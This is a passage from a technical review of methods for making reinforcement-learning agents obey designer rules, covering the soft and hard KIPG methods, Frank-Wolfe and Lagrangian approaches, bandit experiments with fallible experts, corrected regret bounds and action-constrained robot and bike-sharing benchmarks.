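A city may have some guidelines that it must follow and others that it would like to follow. To handle both, Roy and colleagues first add the soft rule to the bracket I − π, as in the soft method, and then solve the linear programme with the hard rule as its constraint. In their example, the soft rule gives the lockdown of an open shop a target of −1, and the hard rule sets the lockdown score to +1 when people are in hospital.

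Both rules concern the same score. When somebody is in hospital, the hard rule fixes that score in the programme, so the soft rule does not affect the solution. This gives the hard rule priority, as intended, but does not ensure a lockdown. If the other two actions have scores of 0, a lockdown score of +1 gives lockdown a probability of only 57.6%.

When nobody is in hospital, the soft rule affects the solution only by changing the sign of a gradient. Suppose the agent has just locked down a shop, the probability of that action was 66.5% and Q is positive. With a soft rule of weight α, the bracket is 0.335 − α. If α = 0.25, the bracket is positive and the lockdown score goes to its upper limit, as it would without the rule. If α = 0.5 or α = 5, the bracket is negative and the score goes to its lower limit. The size of the weight matters only because it determines this sign, and any gradual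 compromise has to come from averaging over many rounds.

If both rules were hard, they would require the same action to have scores of −1 and +1 whenever a shop was open and somebody was in hospital, so the linear programme would have no solution. If both were soft, the score would be a compromise between the two. A designer with several hard rules therefore has to rank them, or write them as inequalities and check that some set of scores satisfies them all.

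### When the policy starts outside the rule

The averaging step preserves a rule that already holds. If the lockdown score is −1, the solution's score is also −1, so their average is −1 whatever the reward. This guarantee justifies calling the method "hard", but it applies only if the rule holds at the start.

In the study by Roy and colleagues, the agent first learns from the simulator and then has to adapt to a new rule, so its scores will usually miss the target. Each update multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − γ, and the product of these factors over several updates is the fraction of the original distance that remains.

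| Step sizes | Distance left after ten steps | Distance left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 35% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 29% | 29% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 0% |
| 2/3, 2/4, 2/5, … | 1.5% | 0% |
| 1, 2/3, 2/4, … | 0% | 0% |

Halving the step each time never closes the gap. When every step is smaller than 1, the gap closes only if the sum of the steps grows without limit, and the instruction to reduce γ as learning progresses does not guarantee that it will. The standard schedule in the last row closes the gap at once because its first step is 1, but that step also replaces everything the agent has learned with the solution of a single linear programme. A gentler fix is to set only the affected scores to their targets before training continues.

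Another gap appears if ordinary boosting continues between the averaging steps, as Roy and colleagues' description suggests. Suppose each boosting stage adds 0.4 to the lockdown score and the averaging step then removes a tenth of the distance to the target. The two effects balance when the distance after averaging is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 3.6. For a target of −1, the score settles at 2.6, even if it started on target. Reducing γ makes the distance larger. This cannot happen in Wang and colleagues' boosting method, because the averaging step is the only update.

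### A fixed score is not a fixed probability

As in the soft method, a score can stay exactly on target while the action's probability changes with the other scores.

| Lockdown score | Two other scores at 0 | Two other scores at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.5% | 96.5% |
| −6.2 | 0.1% | 13% |
| −11.2 | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

*Probability of a lockdown.*

With the paper's example target of −1, the probability of a lockdown is 15.5% when the other two actions have scores of 0. To lower it to 0.1%, the designer needs a target of about −6.2. If reward later lowers the other scores to −5, the same target gives a lockdown probability of about 13%.

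The designer can fix this by naming a permitted action, such as testing, and requiring the lockdown score to be at least 7 lower than the testing score. This condition is linear, so it fits into the same programme and keeps the feasible set convex. The condition keeps the probability of a lockdown at or below 1/(1 + e⁷), or 0.09%, whatever the third action's score.

Suppose the scores start at −5 for lockdown, 2 for testing and 2 for doing nothing, with limits of ±5. The gradient is positive for lockdown and testing and negative for doing nothing. The solution raises testing to 5 and lowers doing nothing to −5, but the new constraint means it raises lockdown only to −2. With γ = 0.5, the new scores are −3.5, 3.5 and −1.5. The probability of testing rises from 50% to 99%, and the probability of a lockdown is 0.09%. The agent has learned from reward without weakening the rule. Over a year of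 weekly decisions, the chance of at least one lockdown is still 4.6%.

### The Lagrangian alternative

Roy and colleagues also propose to avoid the linear programme by using a Lagrangian, an objective that charges a price α, the multiplier, for departing from a constraint. For one score with gradient g, it is

ψ · g − α(ψ − ω)

The derivative with respect to ψ is g − α. The target ω has disappeared, so if α is fixed, the rule becomes a constant push, like a soft rule kept outside the reward product. The soft rule at least reverses its push once the score passes the target, whereas the fixed multiplier keeps pushing in the same direction. (Roy and colleagues call for gradient descent on this expression. Descent would reverse both signs, so reward would lower the lockdown score and the rule would raise it.)

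A Lagrangian enforces a constraint only if the multiplier α equals g, which is 0.40 in the example city, so that the two pushes cancel when the score is on target. The right value changes as the policy does, and Roy and colleagues give no formula for updating α. The usual approach is to raise α while the score is above the target and lower it while the score is below. With a linear objective, this makes the score oscillate around the target, because α is still rising when the score reaches the target. An extra penalty on the squared distance from the target damps the oscillation, and the constraint then holds in the limit but not at every step.

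A linear programme provides the multiplier without any search. Pokutta points out that solvers usually return a dual value for each constraint, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed. For the lockdown rule in the city, that value is 0.40. This is, to a first approximation, how much reward is lost to the rule at the current policy.

### States the agent has not recorded

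The linear programme constrains scores only for recorded states and actions. For all others, the policy relies on fitted functions. In KIPG, these are linear functions of counts, such as the number of people at home near a shop.

Suppose a hard rule sets the lockdown score of every pharmacy to −1, and the fitted score depends only on how many people are in hospital. The training data contain a pharmacy with a score of −1 when nobody is in hospital, and a grocer with a score of 5 when ten people are. A straight line fits both points exactly, so the rule holds on the training data. But in a new week with ten people in hospital, the line gives the pharmacy a score of 5, which breaks the rule.

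More data would reveal the conflict but would not resolve it, because this function cannot distinguish a pharmacy from a grocer. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the general difficulty that a softmax policy with linear scores and fewer parameters than actions cannot represent some policies. The closest fit to the constrained scores may then break the rule even in recorded states.

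Wang and colleagues' limit on F holds for every input because every simple model obeys it. A designer can make a rule hold for every input in the same way, by requiring each fitted function to equal ω wherever the rule's conditions hold. Averages of these functions also equal ω there. The easiest way to build them is to have the code check the conditions whenever it needs a score, using ω if they hold and the learned function otherwise. The rule then covers states the agent has never seen, provided the code checks the conditions correctly, and the linear programme no longer has to enforce it.

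### Why the 1/t rate does not carry over

The 1/t rate applies to minimising a convex loss, or equivalently, maximising a concave reward. A function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Expected reward is not concave in the scores of a softmax policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves this using an example of three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

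| Scores | Probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.6667 |
| ln 9, ln 16, ln 25 | 18%, 32%, 50% | 0.5180 |
| ln 3, ln 4, ln 5 (halfway) | 25%, 33.3%, 41.7% | 0.5917 |

The average of the first two rewards is 0.5923, slightly more than the reward at the halfway point. Even one difference this small means that the convex proof does not apply.

*Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) proves a weaker guarantee, that Frank-Wolfe still approaches a stationary point, where the linear approximation shows no permitted direction of improvement. The gap to stationarity shrinks at a rate of 1/√t, so making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. The proof still requires a smooth objective and a compact, convex feasible set. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas an agent estimates Q from experience.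 A stationary point may be far from the best policy that the rule permits, but these limitations don't affect whether the policy satisfies the rule.

### Averaging probabilities instead of scores

Averaging action probabilities avoids much of the trouble. The rule then becomes the constraint that a lockdown has probability zero wherever the conditions hold. The policies that satisfy it form a compact convex set, so the designer need not invent any limits. The solution to the linear subproblem in each state puts all the probability on the permitted action with the highest Q.

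Suppose the city removes lockdowns from its original policy, which leaves testing at 73.1% and doing nothing at 26.9%. A step of 0.1 towards testing raises testing to 75.8%, lowers doing nothing to 24.2% and keeps lockdowns at exactly zero. If the city had kept its original policy, lockdowns would still make up 23% of decisions after ten such steps, so starting from a feasible policy matters here too.

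Bhandari and Russo (2020), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, show that this update is a gradual form of policy iteration, which switches to the action with the highest Q-value in every state and then recalculates Q. Each step multiplies a bound on the error by 1 − step size × (1 − discount factor). With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the bound falls to 1% of its starting value after 90 steps. Removing forbidden actions leaves a smaller decision problem of the same kind, so the result still applies as long as every state has a permitted action. The result requires exact Q-values and a separate set of probabilities for every state. Bhandari and Russo warn that it does not cover methods that take the linear approximation in the parameters of a softmax, as KIPG does with its scores.

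*A Boosting Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Brukhim, Hazan and Singh, 2021) extends the idea to problems with too many states to list. The method averages policies built from weak models, such as small decision trees, and estimates the gradient by running the current policy. Reward is not concave in the policy's probabilities, but under suitable conditions it has a property called gradient domination: if a policy is far from the best, the linear approximation shows a large possible gain. This restores the 1/t rate, up to errors from the models. The policies must visit the states that matter to the best policy often enough, and the combined models must be able to represent good choices in those states. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) also obtains global guarantees from local optima in the space of policies, guarantees that local optima in the parameters do not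 provide.

None of these three papers adds a designer's rule. To keep forbidden actions at zero, every policy in the average has to give them zero probability in every state, so each weak model needs the same check of the conditions as before. (*Escaping from Zero Gradient*, a 2021 paper, instead applies Frank-Wolfe to the actions themselves, state by state.)

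## Tests of the soft and hard methods, with right and wrong rules

Neither version of KIPG guarantees that a policy will follow its rules. Roy and three colleagues tested both versions in their simulated city, then tried the soft one on one-step problems such as recommending songs. Agents with rules learned much faster in the city, but the results do not include how often they broke them. The song experiments added experts who were sometimes wrong.

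### The simulated city

People in the city live in homes, work in offices, go shopping and sometimes go to hospital. Routes connect these places, and residents normally use the shop in their own neighbourhood. The disease spreads according to the standard SIR model, in which each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. The agent can lock down or reopen a home, a neighbourhood, a route, a shop or a workplace. It can also raise testing at these places by 10%, or do nothing.

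The program chose its own features with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that fit the data. Each feature counts the people and places that satisfy one condition. Because the city cannot observe every infection, the program also uses counts from earlier steps. For each earlier count x, it calculates exp(−(x − y)²), where y is the most recent count, and adds a weighted sum of these values to a base level. Each value is 1 if the two counts are equal, 0.37 if they differ by 1 and 0.02 if they differ by 2, so unless the program rescales the counts, only nearly identical ones contribute much. Without this aggregation, results were on average 10% lower.

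The agent first learned from the simulator and then had to adapt to a ban on closing certain parts of the city. The example rule was again the one against locking down an open shop, and the soft method gave it a weight of 1. The combined method kept this soft rule and added the hard rule for locking shops when people are in hospital. Roy and colleagues compared these agents with one that had no rules and one that used the older advice term of Odom and colleagues. For a fair comparison, the older method also used linear functions instead of trees.

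### Agreement with the true model

The experimenters built the simulator, so they know its exact decision process. A policy passes a test case if its choice matches the one based on that process. The table shows the share of cases passed after 20, 50 and 100 trajectories (recorded runs of the simulator).

| Method | 20 trajectories | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Soft (Bayesian) | 80% | 90% | 94% |
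| Hard (conditional gradient) | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Combined soft and hard | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Older advice method | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Older advice method, opposed rules | 50% | 65% | 70% |

With either the soft or the hard method, 20 trajectories gave better results than 100 without rules. The hard method was slightly better at first, but by 100 trajectories the difference was one percentage point. These results suggest that the code differs from the published formulas. Taken literally, the formulas for the hard method led the agent in the three-action example to the worst action, and a program that followed them could hardly agree with the true model in 95% of cases.

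The soft method and the older one never differed by more than a point. With a single rule of weight 1, they differ only in the soft method's finite target, which had almost no effect here.

In the last row of the table, the older method received both rules with equal and opposite weights. The rules cancelled out, and by 100 trajectories the agent did no better than one without rules. The combined method avoids this because its hard rule takes priority, but it did not improve after 20 trajectories and ended behind both single-rule methods. One possible reason is that somebody is nearly always in hospital during a pandemic, so the hard rule may have overridden the soft one in most test cases.

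None of these figures measures compliance. A policy that passes 95% of cases could lock down an open shop in the other 5%, while one that passes 40% could leave every shop open and fail only by choosing wrongly between testing and doing nothing. Roy and colleagues also do not specify whether the true model's choices take the new ban into account. If those choices do, the rule gives the agent part of the answer. If not, an agent that obeys the ban fails every case in which the true model would lock down an open shop.

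The study comes closest to examining compliance when it analyses the combined policy's weights. In 85% of test cases, the two features with the largest weights for locking down a shop were "people at home in a neighbourhood on the shop's route" and "the shop is open". Roy and colleagues conclude that the agent locks down a shop only when it is open and attracts many people. This is a sensible way to control a disease, but it means the agent locks down open shops, which the soft rule was meant to discourage.

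The study reports no error bars, number of runs or number of test cases. The gap between having rules and having none is large enough to be convincing evidence of faster learning. The gaps of one to five points between the methods may be due to chance.

### Unexpected events

In a second test, part of the population stopped following its usual routine, for instance by gathering at a rally instead of going to work. The experimenters measured how long each method took to pass at least 75% of test cases again.

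| Method | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| Soft, weight 0.5 | 3 |
| Soft, weight 1 | 2 |
| Soft, weight 2 | 1 |
| Hard | 2 |

The times were the same for all three events, and the study does not give their unit. A heavily weighted soft rule worked faster than a hard one. The hard method's speed depends on its step size γ, which the study does not report for this test, so the difference may come more from the settings than from the methods.

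The test also covers only half of the problem, since Roy and colleagues did not measure how long the agent takes to unlearn the rule after a rally ends. A weight of 2 makes this unlearning especially hard.

### Recommending songs with fallible experts

*Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients with Upper Confidence Bound for Relational Bandits* applies the soft method to contextual bandits. In these problems, a user arrives with some context, such as a listening history. The agent picks one option, called an arm, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. It never learns what the other arms would have earned, and its choice does not affect the next user.

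The usual measure is cumulative regret, which *Relational Boosted Bandits* (Kakadiya, Natarajan and Ravindran, 2020) defines as the sum of the differences between the best arm's reward and the reward received. An agent that recommends the wrong song ten times, when the right one would have pleased the user each time, has a regret of 10. The paper's algorithm, RB2, was the baseline without rules. It uses boosted relational trees to predict whether an arm will earn a reward, and adds a few new trees after each batch of users.

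The experimenters simulated three kinds of listener: fans of one artist, followers of the most popular song, and followers of the most popular artist. The program first made 50 random recommendations to find useful logical conditions, such as "the song is by a popular artist". An expert then told the agent which arms to prefer or avoid in which contexts.

Two versions of KIPG used this advice. The plain version applies the expert's preference at full strength from the start, while KIPGUCB adds a confidence term that should make the agent rely on the expert more gradually. Depending on the test, the expert was right all of the time, about 80% of the time or about 60% of the time, and made errors only in the first 50 steps.

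| Expert's accuracy at first | Lowest regret | Second | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plain KIPG | KIPGUCB | RB2 |
| About 80% | Plain KIPG | KIPGUCB | RB2 |
| About 60% | KIPGUCB | Plain KIPG | RB2 |

*The order held at most steps, for all three kinds of listener.*

Even an expert who was wrong 40% of the time at first was better than none. The algorithm itself helps to explain why. After each pull, plain KIPG updates the score of the chosen arm by an amount proportional to

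π · (1 − π ± 1) · (r + 1)

where π is the arm's probability, r is the reward, and the sign is plus if the expert prefers the arm and minus if the expert would avoid it. Reward changes only the speed of the update, not its direction. Without the expert's ±1, the score of every chosen arm would rise, even after a failure.

Suppose an expert is right with probability q and gives the opposite advice when wrong. For a bad arm, the bracket averages 2 − 2q − π, which is zero at π = 2 − 2q. For a good arm, it averages 2q − π, which is positive for all π below 1 if q is at least one half.

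| Expert's accuracy q | Good arm's probability tends to | Bad arm's probability tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

*Long-run effect of the update on an arm that the agent keeps choosing. Each arm has its own probability, and they need not add up to 1.*

An expert who stayed at 60% would therefore leave bad arms almost as attractive as good ones. In the experiment, the advice became correct after step 50 and then steered the policy away from the bad arms. The result shows that KIPG recovers from a poor start, but not how it would perform with an expert who never improves.

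The experimenters' regret calculation may also favour KIPG. They multiplied each reward by the probability the policy gave the chosen arm, so a correct recommendation still adds regret if its probability is below 100%. Over 500 correct recommendations, an agent that gives each a probability of 90% accumulates a regret of 50, while one that gives each 99% accumulates only 5. KIPG drives the probabilities of preferred arms towards 100%, so part of its advantage may come from greater confidence rather than better choices.

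### Five real datasets

The researchers also compared the algorithms on five real datasets, with ten boosted trees and results averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Relational records | What the agent had to choose | Effect of expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 166,486 | Genre of a film | Large improvement |
| IMDB | 938 | Whether an actor worked under a director | Large improvement |
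| Drug interactions | 1,774 | Interaction between two drugs | Smaller improvement |
| ICML co-authors | 1,395 | Whether two people wrote a paper together | Smaller improvement |
| NELL sports | 7,824 | Which sport a team plays | Worse at first, then better |

Total regret stayed high on every dataset for some time. The researchers attribute the differences between datasets to how easy it was for experts to write good rules. In the IMDB example, the rule is that an actor who acted in a film probably worked under its director. This comes close to defining the answer, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Few people could write an equally good rule about which drugs interact.

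On the NELL data, collected by a program that extracts facts from the web, RB2 initially outperformed both versions of KIPG, which the researchers attribute to noisy rules. KIPGUCB later recovered, but relying on the expert gradually had not prevented its early losses. The study does not report how accurate the NELL rules were, so it does not show how inaccurate a rule must be to do harm.

### The regret bound

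The bandit paper also derives an upper bound on regret and uses it to argue that good rules lower regret. The derivation adapts a standard argument for gradient ascent. Let D be the greatest distance between the agent's score and the best score ψ\*, let L be the largest possible gradient, and let γ be the step size. Each update changes the squared distance to ψ\* in a way that depends on the gradient. Adding up these changes over K steps gives

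total regret ≤ D²/(2γ) + γKL²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when γ = D/(L√K), which gives

total regret ≤ DL√K, and average regret per step ≤ DL/√K

The paper instead gives D²L/√K as a bound on the total. The preceding step divides the right-hand side by the sum of the step sizes, making it an average, but leaves the left-hand side as a sum. The formula also has D² where the minimisation gives D, and it subtracts the best reward from the agent's reward, which gives the negative of regret.

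The printed bound cannot apply to total regret. With D = 8 and L = ¼, the steepest slope of the sigmoid that turns scores into probabilities here, the correct formula limits total regret over 500 steps to 45, or 0.09 per step. The printed formula limits the total to 0.72 over 500 steps and 0.07 over 50,000. A single early mistake that loses one unit of reward would exceed both of the printed formula's limits, and later steps cannot undo that loss.

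Even the corrected bound does not apply to KIPG, because the standard argument requires reward to be a concave function of the score. For a concave function, extrapolating along the gradient never underestimates the possible gain. The sigmoid is concave only for scores above zero. At a score of −4, the probability is 1.8%, and moving to +4 would raise it by 96 percentage points, but extrapolating from the gradient at −4 gives a rise of only 14 points. An arm with a low score can therefore have high regret and almost no gradient. The best score ψ\* is also infinite, as with a softmax, so without a limit on the scores, D is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

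The argument also leaves out the rules. It follows the gradient of reward alone, while KIPG adds the expert's push to each update. In the simplest case, where the reward is concave and the rule adds a constant push s, the same algebra produces an extra term in the bound:

−Σ s · (ψ\* − ψ_k)

The sum runs over the K steps. If the rule pushes the score towards ψ\*, the term is negative and lowers the bound. If the rule pushes the score away from ψ\*, the term can add up to |s| · D at every step, so the bound grows in proportion to K and no longer guarantees that the agent improves. This supports the paper's conclusion that regret depends on the quality of the rules, although the published formula does not contain this term.

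### The confidence term

The second derivation concerns the term that makes KIPGUCB trust its expert gradually. It starts from an inequality for averages of independent observations. The probability P that an estimate is off by more than ε after k observations is at most exp(−2kε²). (The two-sided version has an extra factor of 2.) Solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(1/P) / 2k )

The paper omits the square root, so its term shrinks like 1/k instead of 1/√k.

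| Step k | Printed term | With the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Restoring the square root would not be enough, because an arm's probability in KIPG is the output of boosted trees, not an average of k independent observations. The algorithm also replaces P with the distance between the arm's current probability and its presumed true value, apparently 1 for the arm the agent has just drawn. The term then becomes −ln(1 − π)/2k, which is 0.35/k for an arm at 50% and 2.3/k for one at 99%, so the most probable arms get the largest bonus. A normal upper-confidence-bound method gives larger bonuses to arms the agent knows little about, to encourage it to try them.

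The term is always positive, so it weakens advice against an arm but strengthens advice for one. It also fades quickly. For an arm that stays at 50%, the bonuses over the 50 noisy steps add up to about 1.6, while the expert's pushes of ±1 total 50 in absolute size. Such a small correction seems unlikely to explain KIPGUCB's better results with the 60% expert, unless the code differs from the published algorithm.

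### Other evidence on wrong advice

Later experiments with other methods show more clearly when wrong advice does harm. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a bandit that chooses a language model for each query, starting from a prior based on earlier data. Without a prior, its median regret was 78.2. An incomplete prior, drawn from a single subject area and weighted as 1,000 observations, reduced this to 58.3 even though the real queries were more varied. A prior that ranked the models in reverse order raised it to 106.9, 37% worse than no prior. New data can eventually outweigh such priors because they count as a fixed number of observations, whereas KIPG reapplies its rule at every example.

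Advice from a language model can also mislead a bandit. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that a badly worded prompt raised regret above that of an unaided bandit, even though the model had knowledge of the subject. The proposed remedy gives the model's predictions less weight when they prove inaccurate. Its aim is similar to KIPGUCB's, but the weight depends on the accuracy of the model's past predictions as well as the number of steps.

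An expert that always fails can still help an agent that is free to deviate from its advice. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake on which a third of the cells were holes. The expert was a simple route planner that ignored the slipping and never reached the other side. A learner that kept the expert's route but could deviate from it succeeded in 98.5% of episodes. Three other ways of using the same expert succeeded in 28%, 4% and 0% of episodes, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without an expert never left the start. The expert was a controller rather than a set of rules, but a rule can also be broadly right and wrong in its details.

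Golivand and colleagues used a measure closer to compliance, the share of reference rules that the finished policy satisfies. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rules. In the version of Kangaroo without enemies, the agent satisfied all three rules without help, with prior advice, and with a shaped reward, but only two with both prior advice and a shaped reward. In the version with a monkey, it satisfied at most one of four rules in any of these settings. An agent that could ask an expert for advice in its most uncertain states satisfied three, and all four if the expert also named the conditions that justified the advice. With so few rules, a difference of one is weak evidence, but the pattern was the same in another game, Seaquest, where the agent satisfied 21% of the rules without advice, 44% with it, and 75% when the expert named the conditions.

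### Later uses of KIPG

No outside group appears to have published a replication of either KIPG study, and the later uses also come from the University of South Carolina's AI institute (AIISC). An AIISC tutorial (2022) proposed knowledge-infused reinforcement learning for a virtual health assistant that decides what to ask a patient next. *Demo Alleviate* (Roy, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) presented a mental-health chatbot and cited the bandit paper for the part that learns from patients and clinicians. Neither publication reports how well the learning works.

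The institute's more recent work uses other methods. The dissertation abstract of Roy (2025), KIPG's first author, describes building clinical procedures into neural networks as differentiable constraints and does not mention KIPG. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, a 2026 position paper by Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, returns to the problem of the simulated city, where an agent has to obey a new rule after training. It proposes that the agent consult a list of rules before every action, so that a new prohibition takes effect without retraining. Sheth also co-wrote both KIPG papers, but the proposal neither uses nor cites KIPG.

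## Keeping every action permitted during training: Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

The hard version of KIPG fixes one action's score, but the agent's choice also depends on the other scores. Where an action is a list of numbers, such as the power a robot sends to each motor, a designer can constrain the action itself. The rules then define which actions are permitted in each state, and the agent must follow them from the first step of training. Lin and four colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method for this in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, updating actions instead of scores. They proved that the agent never breaks a rule if its policy is a table with one action per state. If the policy is a neural network, the agent relies on a separate correction just before it acts to stay within the rules.

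### Projection layers and the zero-gradient problem

The older remedy is a projection layer at the end of the policy network. The network can output any action u, and the layer replaces it with the closest permitted action a. If the limits are linear, finding a means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic programme. In OptLayer, a version from 2018, the training algorithm calculates how a changes with u, so it can train the network through the layer.

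The layer stops every forbidden action, but it can also stop the network from learning. Suppose a motor's power must lie between 0 and 1, and the network outputs −2. The layer clips this to 0. Suppose also that more power would help, with Q rising at a rate of 2 per unit of power. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's output is

dQ/du = (dQ/da) · (da/du) = 2 · 0 = 0

The factor da/du is zero because an output of −1.9 leads to the same action as −2, so the network gets no signal to raise its output. Lin and colleagues call this the zero-gradient problem and expect it to be worst early in training, when the network's outputs can be far from the permitted set.

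With several motors, part of the gradient can remain. If two motors may use a total power of at most 1, the outputs (0.7, 0.7), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all become (0.5, 0.5). The network can still learn to shift power from one motor to the other, but it can't learn that a lower total would be better. At a corner of the permitted set, the gradient for shifting power can also disappear, because (3, −1) and all outputs close to it become (1, 0). Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this merging of outputs action aliasing.

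A designer can avoid differentiating the projection by treating it as part of the robot's environment. The network then has to learn from experience what an output of −2 leads to. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best attainable value is the same either way. Aliasing remains a problem, because −2 and −1.9 have the same value and a perfect estimate of Q is flat between them. Errors in real estimates can help by leaving some slope to follow.

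In their tests with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions, several runs with a projection layer failed to converge, and projection in the environment often did better. A training penalty based on the distance between the network's output and the executed action reduced the convergence problems. The best penalised version of the layer matched or beat projection in the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

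### Moving towards the best permitted action

Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation (FWPO) starts with a permitted action in every state and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate Q for the current policy, and the gradient of Q with respect to the action.
2. In each state, find the permitted action c that would be best if Q were linear with that gradient.
3. Move the current action a fraction α of the way to c.

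Suppose the two motors, with a total limit of 1, currently use (0.2, 0.2), neither power may be negative, and the gradient is (3, 1). The permitted set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the gradient are 0, 3 and 1, so c is (1, 0). With α = 0.5, the new action is (0.6, 0.1), a total of 0.7. A plain gradient step of the same size would give (1.7, 0.7), a total of 2.4, and any plain step larger than 0.15 would break the limit. The Frank-Wolfe step stays in the triangle for every α between 0 and 1.

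The Frank-Wolfe gap is the dot product of the gradient and c − a, and it is zero at a stationary point. In this example it is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.2) = 2.2.

Lin and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, the value of the policy never falls in any state and the gap shrinks to zero. Their step size for a state with gap g is

α = (1 − γ) · μ · g / (L · D²)

Here γ is the discount factor and μ is the smallest probability with which an episode starts in any state. L bounds how fast the gradient of expected reward can change, and D is the greatest distance between two permitted actions in that state. If G_k is the square root of the sum of squared gaps over all states in round k, then

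Σ G_k² ≤ 2 · L · D_max² / ((1 − γ)³ · μ²)

where D_max is the largest D in any state. The sum runs over all rounds and is still finite, so the smallest gap in the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2). This is the rate that Lacoste-Julien proved for non-convex problems in general.

The theorem requires a finite number of states, exact values of Q, and a compact convex set of permitted actions in each state. The reward and the transition probabilities must also change smoothly with the action. Even then, it guarantees only a stationary point.

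The constants can make the guarantee very weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 equally likely starting states, and L and D_max equal to 1, the right-hand side is 20 billion. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about two trillion rounds. Lin and colleagues instead used a fixed step of 0.05 in their tabular experiment, which keeps every update permitted, but the proof that the value never falls no longer applies.

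The printed step size also has no upper limit. If the reward is nearly linear in the action, L can be so small that α exceeds 1 and the action leaves the permitted set. Capping α at 1 prevents this, and the proof that the value never falls still holds, because it covers any smaller positive step.

### What changes with a neural network

A table lets the program set the action in one state without affecting any other, but a network's outputs all depend on the same parameters. The neural version, NFWPO, therefore uses Frank-Wolfe only to calculate a target action for each state in a batch. It projects the network's output onto the permitted set, moves a fraction α of the way from there to the best action c, and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between the output and this target.

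This solves the zero-gradient problem in the clipping example because the program never differentiates the projection. Projection changes the output from −2 to 0, the best permitted action is 1, and with α = 0.05 the target is 0.05. The derivative of the squared distance to the target is 2 × (−2 − 0.05) = −4.1, so the training step raises the output.

However, the theorem no longer applies. One gradient step brings the output closer to the target but rarely onto it, so the output can still be forbidden, as when it moves from −2 to −1.6. The step also changes the outputs in other states. The policy can also get worse, because Q is now an estimate from another network, the critic. Finally, the random noise that the program adds to its actions for exploration during training can push even a permitted output over the limit.

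In the experiments, Lin and colleagues used an optimisation solver to project every action onto the permitted set before the agent carried it out. The printed pseudo-code omits this step, so an agent that followed it literally would execute forbidden actions. The projection alone guarantees compliance, whatever the network outputs, while Frank-Wolfe improves the training signal.

### How well it worked

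Lin and colleagues used two bike-sharing systems, a communication network and two simulated robots. In the smaller bike-sharing system, the agent distributes 90 bikes among three stations, with at most 35 at each. In the network, it divides traffic among several routes without sending more than 50 packets per second through any link. Reacher, a robot arm, has a limit on the sum of its squared joint torques. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has a limit on total power that depends on how fast its joints are turning.

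The main baselines were versions of DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. One projected the network's output, another also subtracted a penalty from the reward based on how far the projection moved the output, and the last used OptLayer.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection | Projection and penalty | OptLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bike stations (policy as a table) | −1,673 | −2,255 | −2,308 | not tested |
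| Five bike stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Communication network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Reacher | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

*Average return at the end of training over five runs. Higher is better.*

Every method executed only permitted actions, so the violation counts in the study refer to the networks' outputs before projection. On HalfCheetah, NFWPO's output was forbidden in 3% of steps, compared with over 75% for PPO, TRPO and SAC. FOCOPS, which limits violations on average, was at about 15% but earned a low return. With five bike stations, the gradients reaching the network through OptLayer were mostly close to zero, and the network learned almost nothing.

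The simple projection baseline was at a disadvantage because its critic learned from executed actions, while the policy update used the critic's gradient at the network's raw outputs, where the critic had no data. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compares 13 algorithms, including one that trains the critic on the raw outputs instead. The table shows the TD3-based variants under two of the limits that Lin and colleagues used.

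| Method | Reacher | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on executed actions | −4.65 | 6,062 |
| Critic trained on raw outputs | 17.81 | 8,255 |
| Critic trained on raw outputs, with a penalty | 19.70 | 8,475 |
| Frank-Wolfe (NFWPO) | 19.70 | 6,213 |

*Average return over ten runs. The Reacher simulator differs from the one in the previous table, so its returns are not comparable.*

NFWPO was the best TD3 variant on Reacher across a range of limits, but it had no clear advantage on the other robots and took much longer to train with large batches. Much of its 2021 lead over simple projection therefore seems to have come from how the baseline trained its critic.

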